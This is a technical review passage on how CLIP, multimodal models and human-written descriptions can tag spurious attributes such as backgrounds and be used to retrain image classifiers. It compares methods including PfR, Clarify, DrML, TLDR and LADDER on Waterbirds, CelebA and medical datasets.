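Setlur and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to CLIP's contrastive pretraining, which gives an image and its own caption similar vectors and pushes the vectors of unrelated images and captions apart. If most photographs of waterbirds also show water, the captions "waterbird" and "water" go with nearly the same images, so training does little to separate the two captions' vectors.

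They prove this in a simplified model with the following assumptions:

- The class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The attribute $c$ matches it with probability $p > 0.5$.
- An image consists of a noisy class cue $x_r$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$, an exact attribute cue $x_c = c$, and unrelated noise.
- There are four equally common captions, one for each class and one for each attribute value. The pretraining images have the same correlation between class and attribute as the later task.
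- The image encoder $\phi$ and the text encoder $\omega$ are linear and produce two features each. The amount of training data is unlimited.

The encoders minimize the loss

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_t\big[(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t))^2\big]$$

where the first average is over matching images and captions, and the second is over images and captions paired at random.

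If $p$ is 0.95, then 95% of the images captioned "waterbird" have a water background, and 95% of those captioned "water" show a waterbird. The best text encoder gives both captions the features $(1, 1)$, and gives "landbird" and "land" the features $(1, -1)$.

As a result, the prompts for the class and the prompts for the attribute define the same linear classifier. For a waterbird on land, that classifier can be right about the bird or the background, but not both. The image encoder puts more weight on the attribute because the attribute's cue has no noise, so the classifier's prediction matches the background. When the class cue is noisy enough, worst-group accuracy is below chance for the class and close to perfect for the attribute.

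Treating the class prompts and the background prompts as the same classifier correctly predicts that CLIP does worse on the minority groups, but overstates how much worse. CLIP tags at least 90.6% of the backgrounds correctly in every Waterbirds group, so if the two sets of prompts defined the same classifier, it would get at most 9.4% of the birds right in the minority groups. Its actual worst-group accuracy is 59.4%, which shows that its text features for "waterbird" and "water" are partly separate.

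The two-feature limit helps explain the difference. In the proof's matrix for the text encoder, the two features that the encoder keeps have strengths (eigenvalues) of $2$ and $2p$, while the feature that would separate class captions from attribute captions has a strength of $2 - 2p$. At $p = 0.95$, that feature's strength is 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the weaker of the two kept. CLIP has hundreds of features, so it has room to learn this distinction, though the training signal for it is weak.

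The most important assumption for tagging is that the attribute cue has no noise. This is reasonable for a lake that fills most of the picture, but the argument gives no reason to expect accurate tags for an attribute that is hard to see.

There is also direct evidence that CLIP's image vectors preserve the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted random objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 composite images. They compared the vector of each composite with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.82 for a medium-sized CLIP model and 0.91 for the newer SigLIP 2. Networks of the same size trained on class labels scored 0.72 and 0.75.

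A composite's vector is therefore close to "object plus background", so the background is easy to pick out with a text prompt. Part of the similarity may arise simply because the vectors of natural images all lie within a narrow cone and already resemble one another.

### Retraining on the tags

For images, PfR uses group DRO to train only a linear classifier on top of CLIP's fixed image features. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of other methods that Setlur and colleagues ran.

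| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without retraining | 59.4 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary training | 70.7 | 98.8 | 54.8 | 95.0 |
| JTT | 85.9 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 92.7 |
| PfR | 91.1 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 93.2 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 92.3 |

PfR improves worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 20 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA. As with DFR, the image features already contained the information needed to recognize the birds, and the weak point was the classifier on top of them, which here is defined by the class prompts.

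True labels still did better by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.7 on CelebA. Setlur and colleagues give no spreads for these results. If waterbirds on land and blond men are the worst groups, the gaps amount to about 14 of 642 test images and 5 of 180. Each gap is small, but both favor true labels, and one would expect some wrong tags to lower accuracy slightly. Setlur and colleagues also prove a bound on worst-group error that grows with the tagging error.

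PfR's advantage over other methods is less clear on CelebA, where a contrastive fine-tuning method in the same comparison also reached 88.1%. That method reached 90.1% on Waterbirds.

### Do larger and newer models help?

Setlur and colleagues compared three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds. The larger models tagged the background more reliably, with a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap did not shrink when they classified the bird.

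A much larger study supports the second half of this finding. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured zero-shot class prediction on ImageNet (a general test of object recognition), CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to distinguish city cars from country cars, and the two spurious attributes are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

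The table shows the rank correlation between models' accuracy and either their size or their amount of training data. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

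Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. On average, the larger network raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so these results are stronger evidence that a larger network doesn't reliably help than that it hurts.

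The evidence for curating training data is weaker than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars to curation alone, because models trained on a curated dataset averaged 78.7% and models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. But the two averages come from different kinds of models. In the same study, models trained on an unfiltered pool of a billion images and models trained on a filtered dataset of the same size both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the models trained on filtered data did much better, averaging 81.1% compared with 52.7%.

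Other 2026 results for Waterbirds are similar. Zaazou and Thomas got a worst-group accuracy for the class of 51.3% with CLIP and 50.9% with SigLIP 2. Multimodal models that answer questions in text do better. Roder and Schweighofer got 70.6% with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which can follow an instruction to ignore the background. That is more than twice their result for CLIP, but below the 74.9% they got from ordinary training of a ResNet-50 and the 90.7% from DFR with true group labels. CLIP's vectors can also be corrected without retraining. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds roughly 4 to 14% above the best earlier correction.

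These newer tests all measure how well a model predicts the class, so they are weak evidence of how well it tags attributes. A model that fails all of them because it represents the background so strongly could still be an excellent tagger. One UrbanCars result fits this explanation. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both the background and the second object matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Larger models seem to get better at using the context, which is what a tagger of backgrounds has to do.

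### Attributes that are hard to tag

The backgrounds in Waterbirds and the faces in CelebA fill much of the image, and the words for them are common. Many spurious attributes in real data take up less of the image or are harder to describe in common words.

**Small objects.** *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP is best at recognizing prominent objects. The ten hardest categories were objects that were inconspicuous or usually accompanied something else. Many CLIP models also shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes small objects harder to recognize. A surfboard 40 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide would shrink to about two pixels wide.

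Newer multimodal models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) showed that accuracy falls as the relevant detail gets smaller, and that adding an enlarged crop of the detail restores much of the lost accuracy. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested current commercial models on 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Splitting each photograph into up to nine tiles raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

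Part of the loss occurs because some services shrink large photographs before the model receives them. But using tiles also raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 5.3 points on photographs that reached it at full size.

Unlike CLIP with two prompts, these models can answer that they cannot tell, so a pipeline could leave those images out or send them to a person. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. The two Claude models gave a confident wrong answer in 5% and 9% of these cases, compared with 43% and 48% for the two Gemini models. A Gemini tagger would therefore produce many wrong tags that could not be identified from its stated confidence. With Claude, using tiles only after an unsure answer came within 1.4 points of using them for every photograph.

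**Fine distinctions.** Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested models on the photo collection that supplied the birds in Waterbirds. InternVL3, an open multimodal model, answered 99.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to tell birds from groups such as insects. Its accuracy fell to 90.8% for telling bird genera apart and to 61.2% for species within a genus.

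The same study measured accuracy on named attributes of the birds, a task close to tagging. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, averaged over the body parts in each category.

| Model | Colour | Pattern | Shape | Bill length | Body size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.4 | 45.1 | 29.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 31.0 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
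| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.2 | 56.1 | 48.8 | 71.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 | 86.0 | 55.9 |

Between the two Gemini versions, accuracy rose by 14 points for colour and bill length but fell slightly for shape. The multiple-choice questions offered every possible value of an attribute, so a tagger that only has to choose between two values should do better. Still, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the shape of a bird's tail only 23.5% of the time, so its tags would be a poor basis for groups if tail shape were behind a classifier's errors.

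Taggers can also rely on spurious attributes, reporting something because the things that usually accompany it are present. *SpurLens* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects 26 times as often when the picture contained things that usually accompany them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identified 124 spurious correlations behind GPT-4o's errors on questions about real images. Such errors are especially harmful for group labels. If a tagger reports water because the picture shows a waterbird, it moves a waterbird on land into the majority group, and the minority group loses the examples that retraining needs.

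**Rare domains.** In specialized images, a model may represent a difference without connecting it to the right words. Yu and colleagues tested this on MTARSI, a remote-sensing dataset. A linear classifier trained on Qwen3-VL's image features identified 96.0% of the images correctly. The model itself correctly answered 71.3% of multiple-choice questions and 62.9% of true-or-false questions, for which guessing would give 50%. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, the linear classifier got 72.5% correct and the model about 67%.

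The comparison is not entirely even, because the linear classifier learned from labelled examples and the vision-language model answered without them. But labels do not guarantee an advantage. On a dataset of ordinary aircraft photographs, Qwen3-VL answered 92.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the linear classifier reached only 55.7%. For rare domains, though, a few hundred hand-tagged images and a linear classifier may produce better tags than a carefully worded prompt. The hand-tagged images would also make it possible to measure the tagging error. Setlur and colleagues could not do this when they used GPT-4V to tag chest drains in X-rays, because no public labels for the drains existed.

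## What can a person's written description contribute?

A person can directly supply words of the kind B2T extracts from captions. In PfR, the description was a line of text naming the attribute. Other methods take a list of attributes that might matter, or a sentence about a failure the person has noticed. Some methods use the words to tag images, while others train the classifier on the words themselves.

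### From one sentence to training weights

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a web interface in which people complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." The interface shows images of one class, with the classifier's correct predictions on one side and its errors on the other. Suppose someone looks at the waterbirds and fills in "forest". The method then works as follows:

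1. **Prompt.** CLIP compares the word "forest" with each validation image of a waterbird.
2. **Check.** The interface splits these images at a similarity threshold and shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well the split separates errors from correct predictions. If the score is low, the person can try another word.
3. **Tag.** CLIP compares the word with the training images of waterbirds, and those above the threshold get the tag "forest".
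4. **Retrain.** The classifier's final layer learns to minimize the higher of the two average losses:

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{forest}}),\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{other}})\big)$$

With perfect tags, the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set would split into 56 on land (the forest images) and 1,057 on water. In ordinary training, each image has a weight of 1/1,113 in the class's average loss. In worst-group retraining, each forest image has a weight of 1/56, about 20 times as much, and the water images have none, as long as the forest images have the higher average loss. Once their loss falls below that of the water images, only the water images count. A second sentence, such as one about water, can split the landbirds in the same way.

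This is a simpler version of group DRO, without its gradual weights. It also needs a similarity threshold, which PfR avoids by comparing two prompts.

### Training on sentences instead of images

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) presents DrML, a method that trains the classifier on text instead of tagging or reweighting images. The classifier has to work on CLIP's image vectors so that it can also take CLIP's text vectors as input.

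1. Train a classifier on the image vectors in the ordinary way.
2. List attributes that might matter. For Waterbirds, the list has 200 bird species and four places.
3. Combine them in a template to make 800 sentences, such as "a photo of a mallard in the bamboo forest", and vary the wording with CLIP's 80 general templates.
4. Run the sentences through the classifier to find the combinations it gets wrong.
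5. Train the classifier for ten more passes on sentences about those combinations, using each bird's class as the label.

Nobody has to tag the sentences, because the template determines each sentence's group. But Zhang and colleagues took the attributes from the way the datasets were built, so the Waterbirds list already included the spurious attribute. Someone with a new dataset would have to think of the spurious attribute themselves.

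**The gap between images and text.** CLIP keeps image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of their shared space. For photographs and their captions, the average distance between the two vectors is 1.18. Since both have length one, their cosine similarity is only about 0.30. What makes DrML possible is that the difference between an image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$,

$$g = x - y,$$

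is roughly the same for every pair. The approximation is better for classes than for single images: the gap's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall average when measured per class, but 0.70 when measured per pair.

The gap is also perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another. Every image vector therefore contains the same amount of it, $\tau g$, which cannot help a classifier tell classes apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with weights $W$ learns to ignore it. They assume a constant gap, a squared loss with a penalty on large weights, and image vectors that average to zero apart from the gap. The loss then splits into

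$$\tau^2 \lVert W g \rVert^2 + (\text{terms that do not depend on } Wg)$$

and is lowest when $Wg = 0$. It follows that

$$Wx = W(y + g) = Wy,$$

so the classifier gives an image and its caption the same output. In practice, subtracting the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the texts removes most of the gap directly.

The match is less close on real data. A linear classifier trained on images to detect 80 kinds of object had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting the averages raised the caption score to 61.7%.

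Repair also requires transfer from text to images, which is harder than transfer from images to text. On ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on template sentences correctly classified 99.7% of new sentences but only 49.5% of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of variety in the sentences.

**Repair results.** The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent. All the methods use classifiers on CLIP's vectors.

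| Group | Before repair | DrML | Text only, from scratch | JTT | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| Landbird on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Landbird on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

The figures match the validation set, in which the classifier correctly classified 43 of the 133 waterbirds on land before the repair and 74 after it. In the worst group, DrML was three points behind JTT and 18 behind group DRO. Zhang and colleagues write that DrML outperforms JTT and does about as well as group DRO, which holds only for the other three groups.

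On the face dataset FairFace, models learned to classify gender from a training set in which only 0.3% of the faces were of Black people. DrML raised accuracy on Black people's faces from 90.0% to 90.8% and changed accuracy on the other groups by at most 0.3 points. There was little to correct, and group DRO reached only 90.2%.

The third dataset was a version of dSprites, which contains simple coloured shapes. The classifier saw only orange triangles and green squares in training. Using the sentences, Zhang and colleagues correctly identified green triangles and orange squares as failures, with image accuracies of 6.2% and 3.4%. But they also predicted 50.4% accuracy on pink triangles, when the classifier got 98.6% of those images right. They give no repair results for dSprites, so they have no figures to support their claim that DrML can fix errors on kinds of images missing from the training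 data, which would be its clearest advantage over reweighting.

### Letting a language model write the words

DrML needs a ready-made list of attributes and a classifier built on CLIP. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements. Llama 2, an open language model, writes descriptions of images that suit the task, and a keyword extractor turns them into candidate attributes. A small network called an adapter learns to convert CLIP's vector for an image into the features that the faulty classifier computes for the same image. Text vectors can then pass through the adapter to the classifier's final layer.

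For blond people, the attributes with the most errors included "man" and "beard", but also "blue" and "grin". Some words made no sense, so a person still had to filter them. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, keywords from image captions did better than words from the language model Llama 2 at every list length tested. With 200 candidates from captions, on average 67% of the ten images that best matched an attribute belonged to the right group, compared with 56% for Llama 2's words and 45% for common words from Wikipedia.

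The next table shows worst-group accuracy after retraining the final layer on text or on images from the validation set.

| Data for the final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Text | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Images, ordinary training | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Images, group DRO with true groups | 77.9 | 86.7 |

Text helped a great deal, but ordinary training on the validation images did better on both datasets without anyone naming an attribute. This is easy to explain on Waterbirds, because the validation set has each class equally often on land and on water. In every case, Jiang and colleagues selected the model with the best worst-group accuracy, so even the text version relied on true group labels.

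*TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2023) came closer to the accuracy of methods that use annotated images. It is a version of DFR in which text replaces the group-labelled images. A person names the classes and the spurious attribute, and GPT-3.5 writes up to 200 synonyms for each class and attribute value. Two filters then remove unsuitable words. The first keeps a word only if CLIP places it closer to its own category than to any other, and the second keeps a class word only if the existing classifier assigns it to the right class.

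Each training example is the average of two text vectors, one for a class word and one for an attribute word. A linear map converts it into the classifier's feature space. Park and colleagues fit this map on the training images, constraining it to send the gap $g$ to zero, which builds in the property that Zhang and colleagues proved for their classifier. They then train the final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

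With a ResNet-50, TLDR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 85.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.5% and 86.6% for DFR. On SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes of birds and dogs and four backgrounds, TLDR's worst-group accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 22.4% for DFR, but average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 55.8%.

Park and colleagues also tested DrML's sentences in their own setup with a classifier on CLIP. The sentences raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 33.5% to 54.8%, close to DrML's published result. GPT-3.5's longer list of words reached only 47.1% unfiltered, but 73.1% once the unsuitable words were removed.

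TLDR can't discover a spurious attribute. Park and colleagues also used true group labels on the validation set for tuning, including to decide when to stop training. Without early stopping, TLDR's worst-group accuracy was still 92.0% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA, but it fell from 36.2% to 28.3% on SpuCoAnimals. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) applies text-only training to CLIP itself and reports the best worst-group accuracy among methods that use no images.

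### Showing examples of the attribute

A person can also define an attribute with pictures. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, use a small set of example images to infer group labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and use it to turn images into features.
2. Collect 50 pictures of each attribute value, for example with the image generator Stable Diffusion.
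3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights define a direction in feature space, from "water" to "land".
4. Score each training image by how closely its features point in that direction, fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores, and tag each image according to the curve it fits best.
5. Run group DRO on the inferred groups, and choose the final model with inferred labels too.

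Retraining with group labels inferred from a written description gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, each about one point below group DRO with true group labels. It reached these accuracies without true group labels for validation, even though the inferred labels on the Waterbirds training set had an average precision of only 76.3%.

The pictures come from prompts, so the result still depends on someone's choice of words:

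| Source of the example images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The training set itself | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Specific prompts ("bamboo trees", "female celebrity face") | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Less specific prompts ("landbird habitat", "female celebrity") | 80.1 | 87.2 |
| General prompts ("land background", "female person") | 53.1 | 75.6 |

On Waterbirds, the general prompts gave lower worst-group accuracy than the 62.6% from ordinary training, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as robust to the quality of the examples. "Land background" names the correct attribute, but its pictures evidently did not look enough like the dataset's forests. Writing the specific prompts required knowing which backgrounds the dataset's makers had used.

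### How often are people's descriptions correct?

These methods mostly start from an attribute the researchers already knew. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can find such an attribute. They asked 15 computer science students to describe the failures of a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images and wrote one description per set, for 180 in total. Some sets were random errors, and the others came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two algorithms that look for clusters of similar errors.

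To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find new images that might match it and confirmed the matches by hand. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions, and 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

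A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. The algorithms select images on which the network makes many errors, so it may do well on most other images that match the same description. Three students described each set, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' sets.

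An earlier study of machine-learning practitioners, *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), also collected descriptions. Johnson and colleagues note that it did not check whether the descriptions were correct.

Some of Johnson and colleagues' students wanted to test their descriptions on more images. All ten participants in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) found such a test useful. Clarify's score is a quick version of this test. Lee and colleagues had 26 non-experts use Clarify's interface for an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies with other results on the same CLIP network.

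| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 31.1 |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6 | 65.8 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 83.6 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 81.3 | 89.2 |

The averages are optimistic because they use each participant's most successful phrase, which nobody could identify without true group labels. On CelebA, naming the known spurious attribute cannot explain most of the gain. Only four of the 26 most successful phrases mention men, while others include "smiles", "glasses" and "pink", yet worst-group accuracy varied little between participants, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Balancing the classes probably accounts for part of the gain, and a comparison with random phrases would show how much the words matter.

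The participants noticed real failures in the classifier. Of the 19 CelebA phrases listed as best at separating its errors from its correct predictions, nine were "men" or "males". Several others described darker shades of blond, which the classifier also tended to get wrong.

Lee and colleagues also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, where they described 31 failures, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They wrote the descriptions from the first model's errors on the validation set and measured the improvement on the same set, so some of the gain may be due to chance. B2T did worse on several of these classes. Its top keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with them lowered accuracy on the affected images from 45.2% to 44.3%.

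## What does a language model add by reading captions and reports?

A language model can read hundreds of sentences and condense them into a few possible reasons for a classifier's errors. B2T uses a keyword extractor for that step, and Clarify relies on a person. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds a pipeline around the language model and tests it on photographs, chest X-rays and mammograms. The language model receives only text, without the images or the name of the dataset.

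### From features to hypotheses

LADDER studies one class at a time. For waterbirds, it works as follows:

1. **Project.** Fit a linear map $\pi$ that turns the classifier's features $\Phi(x)$ into an estimate of CLIP's vector for the same image.
2. **Subtract.** Average the projected vectors of the correctly classified waterbirds, and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
3. **Retrieve.** From a large collection of sentences, take the 200 that best match this difference (100 for medical images).
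4. **Ask.** Send the sentences to GPT-4o, which returns a list of hypotheses about what the classifier relies on and five test sentences for each.
5. **Score.** Average the text vectors of a hypothesis's five test sentences into one vector, $t_H$, and compare it with every image.
6. **Check.** See whether accuracy falls on the images with low scores, which should lack the attribute.

The difference in step 2 and the score in step 5 are

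$$\Delta = \underset{\text{correct}}{\text{mean}}\; \pi(\Phi(x)) - \underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\; \pi(\Phi(x)), \qquad s_H(x) = \pi(\Phi(x)) \cdot t_H$$

LADDER subtracts in the opposite direction from B2T, so it looks for what the misclassified examples lack, such as an ocean, instead of what they have in common.

Because $\pi$ is linear, the score is a linear function of the classifier's features, just like the output of its last layer. LADDER can therefore detect only attributes that those features represent. This is a mild restriction, since a classifier can't rely on a background that its features don't represent.

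The prompt presents the sentences to the language model as descriptions of features that are present in correctly classified images and missing from the others. It avoids words that would reveal the answer, such as "water", "background" and "tube". For waterbirds, the hypotheses closest to the known spurious attribute were "water bodies like oceans and lakes", "actions like flying or sitting" and conditions such as cloudy skies.

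A language model can also name things that a single keyword cannot express. Ghosh and colleagues added a yellow box and a red box to bird photographs. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of one class's training images, and the positions were random in the other class. GPT-4o captioned the images, and the first hypothesis drawn from the captions was the relative position of the boxes. The other four hypotheses included small birds and birds on branches. The captions already included the positions, so the language model only had to find the pattern. Tagging is harder because a single image vector would have to record which box is on the left.

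On medical images, the hypotheses were more specific than the benchmarks' own attributes. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), they included chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition, and the size of the pneumothorax. Size is hardly a spurious attribute, since a small pneumothorax is probably just harder to see. Balancing the data by size would therefore address a different problem from balancing it by drains.

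### Do the hypotheses hold up?

In the accuracy check, the classifier recognized 97.7% of pneumothorax cases with a chest drain but only 48.1% of those without. On ImageNet, the figures were 95.2% for stethoscopes that matched the hypothesis "Littmann branding" (a stethoscope brand) and 51.3% for those that did not.

However, this is a weak test of whether a hypothesis names the right attribute. For waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% when the bird was "sitting or flying" and 68.6% when it was not. Most birds in photographs are doing one or the other, so the score probably reflected something else, such as the water. Test sentences can easily bring in other attributes. For example, one sentence for the hypothesis that landbirds are in flight describes a bird flying low over a river.

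The check is also partly circular. LADDER retrieves sentences because they resemble the correctly classified images more than the misclassified ones, then uses the same features to compare accuracy, so almost any hypothesis close to the retrieved sentences should show some accuracy gap. A stronger test would collect new images with and without the attribute, as Johnson and colleagues did to test people's descriptions.

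One of the ImageNet tables also appears to contain a copying error. The hypotheses for the horizontal bar, a piece of gymnastics equipment, include "black ant", "yellow flower" and "green leaves", with almost the same accuracies as in the table for ants.

### A cutoff that tags everything

Retraining requires a yes-or-no tag for each image. Ghosh and colleagues treat the score as a logit, a number that the sigmoid function converts into a probability, and assign the attribute when the probability exceeds 0.5. But the sigmoid of zero is exactly 0.5, so

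$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_H(x)}} > 0.5 \quad \text{whenever} \quad s_H(x) > 0$$

CLIP similarities are almost always positive. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues used them to grade captions in *CLIPScore* (2021) and never observed a negative value. With the same version of CLIP that LADDER uses for photographs, the similarities generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4. A similarity of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60, and one of 0.1 gives 0.52. Taken literally, the rule would tag nearly every photograph as having an ocean, including photographs of forests.

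The projection does not solve this. A least-squares fit with a constant term reproduces the average CLIP vector of the training images, so the average score for any hypothesis equals CLIP's own average similarity. Scaling the scores, for example by the factor of about 100 that CLIP uses in classification, would not help either, because it leaves their signs unchanged. The rule needs to subtract an offset, such as the average score or, as in PfR, the score of an opposite prompt, but the LADDER paper specifies neither.

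If every image got the same tag, the groups would simply be the classes, and the repair would only balance them. This would still help on Waterbirds, because LADDER refits the classifier on the validation set, where backgrounds are already balanced.

LADDER's published results probably came from a different rule than the one its paper describes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reran LADDER's official implementation and describe its repair as using the $n$ images with the highest scores and the $n$ with the lowest. A ranking needs no offset and always provides images of both kinds. Someone who follows the LADDER paper instead of the code could get much worse tags.

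### One last layer for each hypothesis

LADDER does not have to decide which hypothesis is right. It repairs the classifier separately for each one:

1. Combine the tags for one hypothesis with the known classes to form groups.
2. Draw a balanced set from the held-out data and refit the last layer on it, as in DFR.
3. Repeat for the other hypotheses. Each gets its own last layer, or head, on top of the same features.
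4. For a test image, find the hypothesis with the highest score and use its head.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried weighting each training example by $1/P(y \mid a)$, the inverse of its class's frequency among images with the same tag, but this worked less well than the balanced sets. With perfect background tags on Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 63.5 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.02. These weights make the two classes count equally within each background, but land images still have more total weight than water images.

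The rule for choosing a head picks the one whose attribute is most clearly present, but the errors LADDER targets occur when an attribute is absent. This may work on Waterbirds, because a waterbird without water has a forest behind it, and one of the landbird hypotheses is a bamboo forest. A chest X-ray without a drain has no such counterpart. The rule would mostly assign the head that corrects for drains to patients who have one, and would give patients without a drain a head fitted for some other hypothesis. The scores are also hard to compare, because some sentences fit almost any image better than others do. Averaging the heads' predictions would avoid both problems.

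### Results on photographs

The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Ghosh and colleagues measured. They used two image networks, a ResNet-50 for the photographs and chest X-rays and an EfficientNet for the mammograms. NIH contains chest X-rays in which the classifier has to detect pneumothorax. RSNA and VinDr contain mammograms, with calcifications (calcium deposits) as the spurious attribute. CRT refits the last layer with balanced classes and uses no groups.

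| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 87.3 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| JTT | 84.5 | 87.2 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 87.1 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
| DFR, true groups | 88.2 | 87.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| LADDER | 91.4 | 88.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.5 |

LADDER has the highest figure on all five datasets. On the photograph datasets, though, its lead over methods that use true group labels depends on weak results for the older methods. Kirichenko and colleagues' own DFR results are close to LADDER's, at 1.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 0.6 points lower on CelebA.

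Zhang, Wang and colleagues also got lower figures for LADDER, averaging 89.6% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA over ten runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.5 points. The original results are within the normal range of single runs, but on the high side.

On CelebA, the hypotheses seem to matter little. Balancing the classes alone gave 87.3%, which accounts for 25 of the 27 points LADDER gained over ordinary training. The effect looks larger on Waterbirds, where LADDER scored 12 points above CRT, but part of that difference may come from the balanced backgrounds in the validation set.

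LADDER's advantage over DFR was greater with a vision transformer, a different type of image network. LADDER reached 84.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 76.2% for DFR and 51.2% for ordinary training. On CelebA, the figures were 83.4%, 81.1% and 46.8%.

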